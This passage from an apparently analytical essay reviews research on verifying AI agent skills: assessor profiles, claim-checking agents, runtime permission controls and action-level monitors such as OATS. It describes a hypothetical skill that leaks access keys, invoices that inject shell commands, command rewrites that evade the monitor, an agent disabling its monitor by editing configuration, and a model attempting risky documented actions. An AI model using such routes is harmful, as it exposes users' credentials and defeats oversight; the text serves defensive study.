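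### An independent profile of a skill

Pandey and colleagues propose that a registry or outside assessor write the account of what a skill can access, instead of relying on its author. The assessor would examine the package, list its capabilities with the evidence and any uncertainty, and sign the result for that version. An invented profile of invoice-reader might look like this:

```
Skill:      invoice-reader, version 1.2
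Package:    [hash of the exact files]
Assessor:   [name and signature]
Can do:     read and write files
            read environment variables   (script, line 14)
            send data to an outside host (script, line 31)
Evidence:   code read in full; one sandbox run
Unknown:    behaviour on paths the run did not reach
```

A user would learn about the two behaviours that the skill's author left out. The profile wouldn't show that they were malicious, but the user could ask why a tool for adding up invoices needs either one.

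Pandey and colleagues didn't build or evaluate a system for producing such profiles, and they say it remains to be tested whether the profiles would help users make better decisions. They did build the scanner that could supply the information, and their results suggest that an assessor would need to both read and run each skill. Of the 336 listings flagged as threats by either method, 292 were flagged only by reading the files, 33 only by running the skill in a sandbox, and 11 by both.

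The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in what each method can observe. Errors may also explain much of it, at least for threats, because the sandbox phase reported only three types of threat, and two were already known to produce false alarms.

To look for missed threats, they read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had passed. They found none, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of passed listings are threats. But this is only weak evidence that the scanner catches threats, because if one skill in 300 is malicious, a random sample of 140 unscanned skills has a 63% chance of containing no malicious ones.

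The proposed profile covers what a skill can access but not how well it works, and no list of capabilities could expose the author's false promise. An assessor could expose it by adding separate test results for text invoices and scanned ones.

### Testing the claims one by one

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, go further and describe a working prototype that tests what developers claim. They also use the terms "trust-by-declaration" and "claim-to-capability gap". Their system covers ordinary agent skills and trained AI models, such as image classifiers, and works as follows:

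1. A developer signs a skill or model and submits it.
2. A verifying agent, which runs on the language model DeepSeek-v3, separates the declaration from the code or trained model.
3. The agent lists the claims. For an AI model, these include the test set and the score the developer reports. For a skill, they cover how to start it, what it requires, what it can do, and how it handles data and failures.
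4. The agent checks each claim. It runs an AI model on the declared test set and compares the result with the reported score. For a skill, it compares each claim with the scripts and other files and records a match, a miss or "uncertain".
5. The agent signs a report, and the system calculates a trust score. If the score is too low, the system rejects the submission.

The system records the reports on a blockchain, a shared record that several organisations keep copies of so that none can change it unnoticed. The skills are stored elsewhere under their hashes, so anyone who downloads one can check that it is the version the agent examined. The blockchain protects the report from tampering but doesn't make it more accurate.

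The trust scores use two formulas:

```
AI model:  score = exp(−γ × |claimed result − measured result|)
Skill:     score = average value of the verdicts on its claims
```

The constant γ sets how much a false claim lowers a developer's score. If γ is 5, a developer who claims 95% accuracy for a model that achieves 85% gets a score of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Suppose a match is worth 1, "uncertain" 0.5 and a miss 0. If the agent finds four claims in invoice-reader's declaration and all but the one about scanned invoices match, the average score is 0.75. The hidden data transfer doesn't affect the score, because the agent starts from what the author declared. If the author fixed the problem with scans, invoice-reader could score 1 while still leaking access keys. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the check for skills finds unfulfilled claims but isn't designed to find undisclosed behaviour.

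Averaging can also hide one serious failure among many trivial successes, as with the match percentages for MCP servers.

The researchers tested the AI-model check on 50 small models, 40 with honest descriptions and 10 with deceptive ones, and it classified all 50 correctly. But they had designed the deceptions themselves, and catching 10 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of only about 75%.

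The test of ordinary skills is more relevant here but was less successful. The agent checked 1,478 claims from 171 popular ClawHub skills, an average of nearly nine per skill, and was right about 83.91% of the claims. If the errors were spread at random, the agent would get every claim right for only about 22% of the skills. A reviewer could use such a report to decide where to look, but rejecting a skill because of one "miss" would be risky.

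The AI-model check also has a weakness, because the developer names the test set. A dishonest developer could therefore prepare for the test, as in the earlier example of a registry that always uses the same invoices.

### Who would pay for the tests and vouch for the tester?

Testing competence takes a lot of work because each kind of task needs its own test. Koc and colleagues consider running a skill in a sandbox and watching its actions the most accurate way to assess risk, but acknowledge that this would be difficult for a whole registry. Measuring how well skills work would take even more runs. Testing every skill in their data on 40 tasks, with and without the skill, would take 67,453 × 80, or about 5.4 million runs, not counting repeated tests or retests after updates. Someone would also have to write the tasks and work out the right answers.

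Whoever pays could affect the results:

- If authors pay, an assessor who fails too many skills may lose customers. Authors who give their skills away may also gain too little from a good result to cover the fee.
- If the registry pays, it can test everything in the same way. But it may also want a large catalogue, and the cost rises with every upload.
- If a company pays for the skills it uses, it has good reason to want honest results. Other companies may then repeat the same tests unless it shares them.

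I think the most realistic arrangement is for registries to run cheap scans on every skill and for companies to pay for competence tests of the few they depend on. Most skills would then have no competence test, and registries should state this in those skills' listings.

The assessor also needs checking. A signature on a test report proves who wrote it, but not that they tested the skill well. Gao and colleagues' system gives trust scores to skills and the agents that submit them, but not to the verifying agent. The evidence on existing scanners also comes largely from interested parties, since Koc's and Pandey's teams both include people from organisations whose scanners they studied.

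An assessor could make its work easier to check by publishing old test sets after replacing them. Others could then rerun the tests on the same version of the skill and compare results. This would work well for invoice-reader, where a total is either right or wrong. It would be harder for a skill that writes marketing copy, because two honest assessors might disagree about how good the copy is.

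## Can a skill be held to its declaration while it runs?

Checks before installation can't reveal everything a skill will do, but the host can still limit the skill when it runs. Invoice-reader's author declared that the skill reads files, writes files and runs shell commands, but not that it uses the network. That omission hides the script's attempt to send data to an outside server, but the attempt would fail if the host blocked all undeclared access.

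Authors would then notice omissions but not unnecessary entries, so declarations would probably drift towards asking for too much, as Android permissions did.

### What agent products enforce today

The closest thing to such a list is `allowed-tools`, though according to Agent Skills, support for it may vary between products. The same field could loosen controls in one product and tighten them in another. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it only pre-approves tools and "does not restrict which tools are available". In Docker Agent, some skills run in a separate copy of the agent, and the field can restrict which of the original's tools that copy inherits.

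Claude Code has other controls that do restrict tools:

| Control | Who sets it | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` | Skill author | Listed tools run without a prompt | Until the user's next message |
| `disallowed-tools` | Skill author | Listed tools become unavailable | Until the user's next message |
| Deny rules | User or organisation | Matching tools are blocked for every skill | Until someone changes the rule |
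| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Organisation | Claude Code ignores `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills | Until someone changes the setting |

The first two can't protect a user from a dishonest author, who could leave out `disallowed-tools`. Even an honest author's restriction ends with the user's next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation, so the agent could follow them later with its usual tools.

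An author can also use `allowed-tools` to run a command that the model has no chance to refuse. Claude Code runs shell commands embedded in SKILL.md before the model sees the text, and the model receives their output. These commands never trigger a permission prompt. In the ordinary permission modes, Claude Code cancels the skill if nothing allows the command, but the author can allow it through `allowed-tools`. A user's deny rule would still block the command, and a separate setting turns off embedded commands in most skills.

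Claude Code applies a project skill's `allowed-tools` even when running non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted, so Anthropic advises users to review the field before running Claude Code on someone else's project.

Pre-approval can also be much broader than the task. Xia and colleagues describe an example from GitHub Copilot CLI's documentation in which a skill for converting images can pre-approve the whole shell to run one script. They also compared eight agent systems and found that all eight control actions through mechanisms that aren't specific to skills, such as approval rules and sandboxes. Many of these products let a user put strict limits on an agent, but those limits don't hold each skill to its own declaration.

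### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a runtime that would hold a skill to its declaration while it runs. Each skill comes with a verification level and a signed list of permissions, such as writing to a particular folder or contacting a particular host. The verification level determines when a person must approve an irreversible action, meaning one the runtime can't undo by itself. Sending an email is irreversible, but writing a file is reversible if the runtime holds the change in a buffer and can roll it back.

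| Level | What it requires | Irreversible actions that run without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing; this is the default | None |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the list | Those on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents inclined to cause damage | Those on the list, with a check between rounds that can end the session |
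| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within the list | Same as "tested" |

The name "declared" is slightly misleading, because the author's word isn't enough and someone the operator trusts has to vouch for the skill. At this level, the runtime also stops prompting for approval of listed actions, so most of the extra freedom depends on one person's review. Testing adds monitoring but no more freedom. Metere calls the formal level "aspirational".

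It isn't entirely clear how the runtime treats actions outside the list. In one passage, it denies them outright. In another, it sends irreversible ones to an approver, which may be a person. The first rule would keep a skill from ever going beyond its list, while the second would let it take irreversible actions outside the list with approval.

The operator sets the level before the session, and the agent can't raise it. Changing the skill's files would require verifying the skill again, but verification, like a signature, wouldn't cover instructions on an outside web page.

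### The two-way criterion

To pass the tests, a skill must run without any mismatch between the runtime's log and what actually happened. Metere defines this for a fixed set of files or other objects the agent can change:

- s₀ is the state of those objects before the run, and s₁ is their state afterwards.
- D is the collection of observed changes between s₀ and s₁. (In Wu and colleagues' comparison, D stood for declared capabilities.)
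- S is the collection of irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out.

Each entry in D and S consists of an operation and its target, such as "delete march.pdf". The run passes only if D = S, counting repeated entries. Suppose that invoice-reader ran with permission to overwrite a file of totals:

```
S = {overwrite totals.csv}
D = {overwrite totals.csv, delete march.pdf}
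```

This run fails because something deleted an invoice and the log has no matching record of the deletion. It would also fail if the log listed a deletion that never happened. The criterion therefore catches actions that bypass the approval step, false log entries, actions that silently fail, and actions that affect the wrong target.

It doesn't compare the contents of the files. If invoice-reader overwrote `totals.csv` with a total that was too low, D would still equal S. Metere also acknowledges that an agent could read data and send it out through a channel that changes none of the monitored objects and leaves no trace in the log.

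The criterion doesn't directly test the declaration either. A skill that deleted every invoice would pass if the runtime had approved and logged each deletion. To show that a skill stays within its declaration, a tester would also have to check that every action in S is on the list of permissions. D = S shows that the log is reliable enough for that check to be worth doing.

### What Metere tested

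Metere's main experiment tested 27 combinations of the number of files, agents and rounds, with 200 runs of each combination under each of five conditions, for a total of 27,000 runs. One condition had no fault, and each of the others had one of the four faults the criterion is meant to catch. The check made no mistakes. This is reassuring about the software, but the result follows almost automatically from the definition, since each fault makes D differ from S.

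A second experiment used 9,724 requests that language models had written for Discord and Telegram, about half of them intended as attacks. An unprotected system blocked none of the attacks. Metere's open-source runtime blocked 76.3% with no false alarms, and a version with an added behaviour monitor blocked 80.2% with false alarms on 0.6% of the legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to attempts that weren't really attacks, such as refusals and malformed text, and reports 100% detection among requests containing one of the faults the system was built to detect. This result is weak evidence of how well the system detects other attacks.

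Neither experiment measured whether published skills that reach the "tested" level later stay within their permissions, or whether the levels reduce how many approvals people have to give, so both claimed benefits are unproven. Metere works for Enclawed, which shares its name with the software in the experiments.

### Does asking about every action work?

Metere argues for verification partly on the grounds that, without it, the runtime must request approval for every irreversible action, and a busy operator will start approving requests without reading them. Metere doesn't cite a user study for this claim about operators.

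Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, cite a May 2026 post in which OpenClaw acknowledged that users turn on unattended mode once prompts arrive faster than they can read them. This admission is more believable because it goes against the company's interest, but it is still an anecdote. Claude Code's setup checkup offers to make auto mode, which is designed to eliminate prompts, the user's default. This suggests that Anthropic considers frequent prompts a burden, though it isn't evidence that people approve harmful requests.

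Taneja and Weber measured how many prompts an agent might cause. When an agent tried to install and test 53 skills, their software stopped it 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. Allowing ordinary shell commands would have removed 145 of these interruptions and left about 0.5 per skill. Someone who installs one skill a month could probably manage either rate, but someone supervising many agents might not.

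Approval fatigue seems very plausible to me, but neither paper shows how quickly it sets in. A direct test would mix harmful requests with harmless ones at different rates and record how many of the harmful ones people approve.

### Rules for individual actions

Taneja and Weber's software, OATS, applies the operator's rules to each command just before the agent runs it. They argue that scanning a registry can show whether a skill is malicious, but not whether a particular company permits a particular action.

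To show the difference, they examined 66,192 skill versions from ClawHub, of which all three scanners and ClawScan rated 29,257 clean. Of those, 705 instructed the agent to do something many operators would forbid, usually to download code and run it immediately. One publisher, whose skills all use the same installer, accounted for 506 of the 705, and the other 199 came from 134 publishers.

In a hand check of 100 of the 705, OATS had classified 92 correctly, and none of the 92 showed signs of malice. Their authors had openly declared what they wanted the agent to do. An operator may therefore need to allow less than a skill's author has honestly declared.

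OATS works in two steps:

1. It assigns the command to one of 33 classes, such as ordinary shell use or access to credentials. If several classes fit, it picks the most severe.
2. It looks up that class and the affected resource in a record of past approvals, then allows, holds or blocks the command.

No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive text in a skill can't influence it. A check takes about 68 milliseconds. Thirteen classes of action, including destructive commands and credential access, can never become automatic.

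In a live test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to install skills that had clean ratings but whose documentation included an action from one of those 13 classes. It attempted such an action with 23 of the 53 skills for which it ran any command, and OATS stopped it in all 23 cases. However, the researchers identified the attempts from OATS's own classifications, so a dangerous command that OATS mistook for an ordinary one wouldn't have been counted.

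In a separate benchmark, Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that didn't change their effect. OATS classified 75% of the rewritten versions correctly, or 52% if each of the eight rewriting techniques counts equally. It caught none of the three cases in which one command downloads a file and later ones run it, because it checks each command separately. An agent with shell access could also turn OATS off by editing the configuration that installs it.

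The combination of registry verdicts and action rules in the paper's title is mostly a proposal so far. For example, an operator could require approval for every action by a skill that a scanner had flagged, whatever its record. The researchers haven't measured how well this works. They also sell OATS and didn't compare it with a competing product.

### How many approvals are enough?

An approval record can reduce the number of prompts, but only if the software knows when to stop asking. By default, OATS stops after ten approvals in a row for any class that can become automatic. Taneja and Weber criticise this default themselves and derive a better one:

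```
(1 − ε)^N = δ
N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up
```

Here ε is the highest failure rate the operator will tolerate, and N is the number of approvals in a row. δ, which the researchers set at 5%, is the chance of N successes in a row if the true failure rate is ε. At that setting, ten successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

| Tolerated failure rate | Approvals needed in a row | Expected total approvals |
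|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because one rejection resets the count. They are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator tolerates, so a more reliable agent would need fewer approvals.

The purpose is to spare people from approving so many actions that they stop paying attention, but they may first have to approve hundreds. If they are already approving prompts without paying attention, 59 approvals in a row are weak evidence that the actions were safe. Taneja and Weber also point out that the record measures how often the agent fails under supervision, while the operator needs to know how often it will fail when unsupervised.

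### Invoice-reader under three sets of permissions

Suppose a host enforces a skill's list strictly. It runs the skill's Python script in a sandbox that allows only the listed access, and gives the agent only the listed tools while the skill is active. The host starts the script directly, so the script doesn't need the shell. If the list permits shell commands, they run with the agent's usual access.

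| Event | Full agent access | Declared: read, write, shell | Shell removed: read, write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script adds up ordinary PDF invoices | Works | Works | Works |
| The script reads environment variables | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the host clears them | Succeeds unless the host clears them |
| The script sends data to an outside host | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A malicious invoice persuades the agent to send keys with a shell command | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
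| The script overwrites last month's totals | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The agent runs a separate text-recognition program on a failed scan | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| The script records a scanned invoice as zero | Wrong total | Wrong total | Wrong total |

Enforcing the declaration stops the leak that invoice-reader's author wrote into the script, but data could still leak through the shell, which the skill never needed. Removing the shell prevents that, but it also removes a workaround that might have worked for the scanned invoice. In Claude Code, the declared list wouldn't produce the middle column, because the agent would keep its full access and face fewer permission prompts.

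The sandbox around the script is essential because the data transfer would happen inside the running program. Only a command such as `python extract.py`, which looks like ordinary shell use, would be visible to OATS. Limits on some tools also don't help if another tool can do the same thing. Xia and colleagues tested Deep Agents, an open-source agent program from LangChain, and found that its rules for file tools didn't cover file access through the shell.

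### Harm within the permitted access

Even the strictest column in the table allows a good deal of harm. If "write files" covers the user's whole home folder, the script could add a line to the user's shell startup file, and that line would later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Metere's permissions reduce this risk by naming a path or host. Invoice-reader could work with permission to read one folder of invoices and write one file of totals.

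Narrow permissions can still be abused. If invoice-reader needed to upload totals to a cloud storage service, a rule allowing only that service might not stop the script from uploading them to the author's own account there. Money-radar could recommend the products that paid its publisher without breaking any access rule. Taneja and Weber found similar cases among skills that ClawHub had declined to clear, including one that sends messages to a fixed address and one with far more access to private data than its purpose requires. OATS can't detect these from individual commands, though a scanner that reads the whole skill might.

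A skill's author could also declare every permission "in case they are needed", and the skill would then never violate its declaration. Enforcement would be useless unless a user, registry or employer refused to accept such a list.

A host can give invoice-reader permission to open a scanned invoice, but that doesn't make the skill any better at finding the total. Catching a false claim of competence requires checking what the skill or agent produces.

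### Checking behaviour and results

Red Hat's AgentTrust is an open-source program that tests whether an agent keeps to the abilities listed in its agent card. It generates three kinds of request from the card. A weather agent might be asked for today's weather in Paris, to schedule a meeting, and, as a "near miss", how much snow fell in Boston last winter. The agent should answer the first request and decline the other two.

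A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. Where AgentTrust can also see which tools the agent used, it adjusts the score:

- Using a declared tool for a request outside the agent's scope halves the score for that reply.
- Answering from memory when the agent should have used a tool reduces it to zero.
- Using an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero.

The tool record can reveal a contradiction that the reply doesn't show, such as when an agent refuses a request after calling an undeclared tool. Red Hat says violations cluster around near misses but gives no counts or error rates. The program handles only single exchanges, and the model that scores the replies may share the tested agent's blind spots. The program audits agents after the fact and doesn't block anything.

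AgentTrust mainly checks whether an agent stays within its role, not how well it does the job. Suppose an agent built around invoice-reader correctly reads the total from a scanned page without calling the script. AgentTrust could give it zero for skipping the expected tool. If the agent ran the script, it could get full marks even if it reported a wrong total.

A verifiable skill contract comes closer to testing competence. The skill comes with conditions that a separate verifier checks against evidence from the run, and the result is "passed", "failed", "inconclusive" or "verifier error". Xia and colleagues identified this design mainly in research systems. In one system, ContractSkill, a skill for using websites can have a condition for each step, which the verifier checks against the page, so a failure shows which step went wrong.

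An invented contract for invoice-reader might require:

```
one result for every PDF in the folder
each result is a total or "could not read"
each total = sum of the line items + tax
```

If the script recorded a scanned invoice as zero, the first two conditions would pass. The verifier couldn't find any line items to compare with the total, so it should mark the third condition "inconclusive". The user would then know to look at that invoice, although the skill would be no better at reading it.

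The contract can accept wrong results or reject correct ones if its conditions are poorly chosen. If the author wrote only the first two conditions, the wrong total would pass, and a rule that every invoice must list tax separately would reject some correct invoices. Someone other than the author may need to write or review the conditions, and the verifier needs testing too.

Agent products currently offer much less support for holding a skill to its declaration while it runs than for permissions. In Xia and colleagues' comparison of eight systems, the functions for supplying skills, loading them and controlling their actions were present in 47 of 48 cases, although 11 of those depended on a particular channel or setting. Across the whole comparison, there were 15 cases where a function was partial or the researchers couldn't establish it, and 14 of these involved recording what happened,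 checking it, or using the results to improve the skill.
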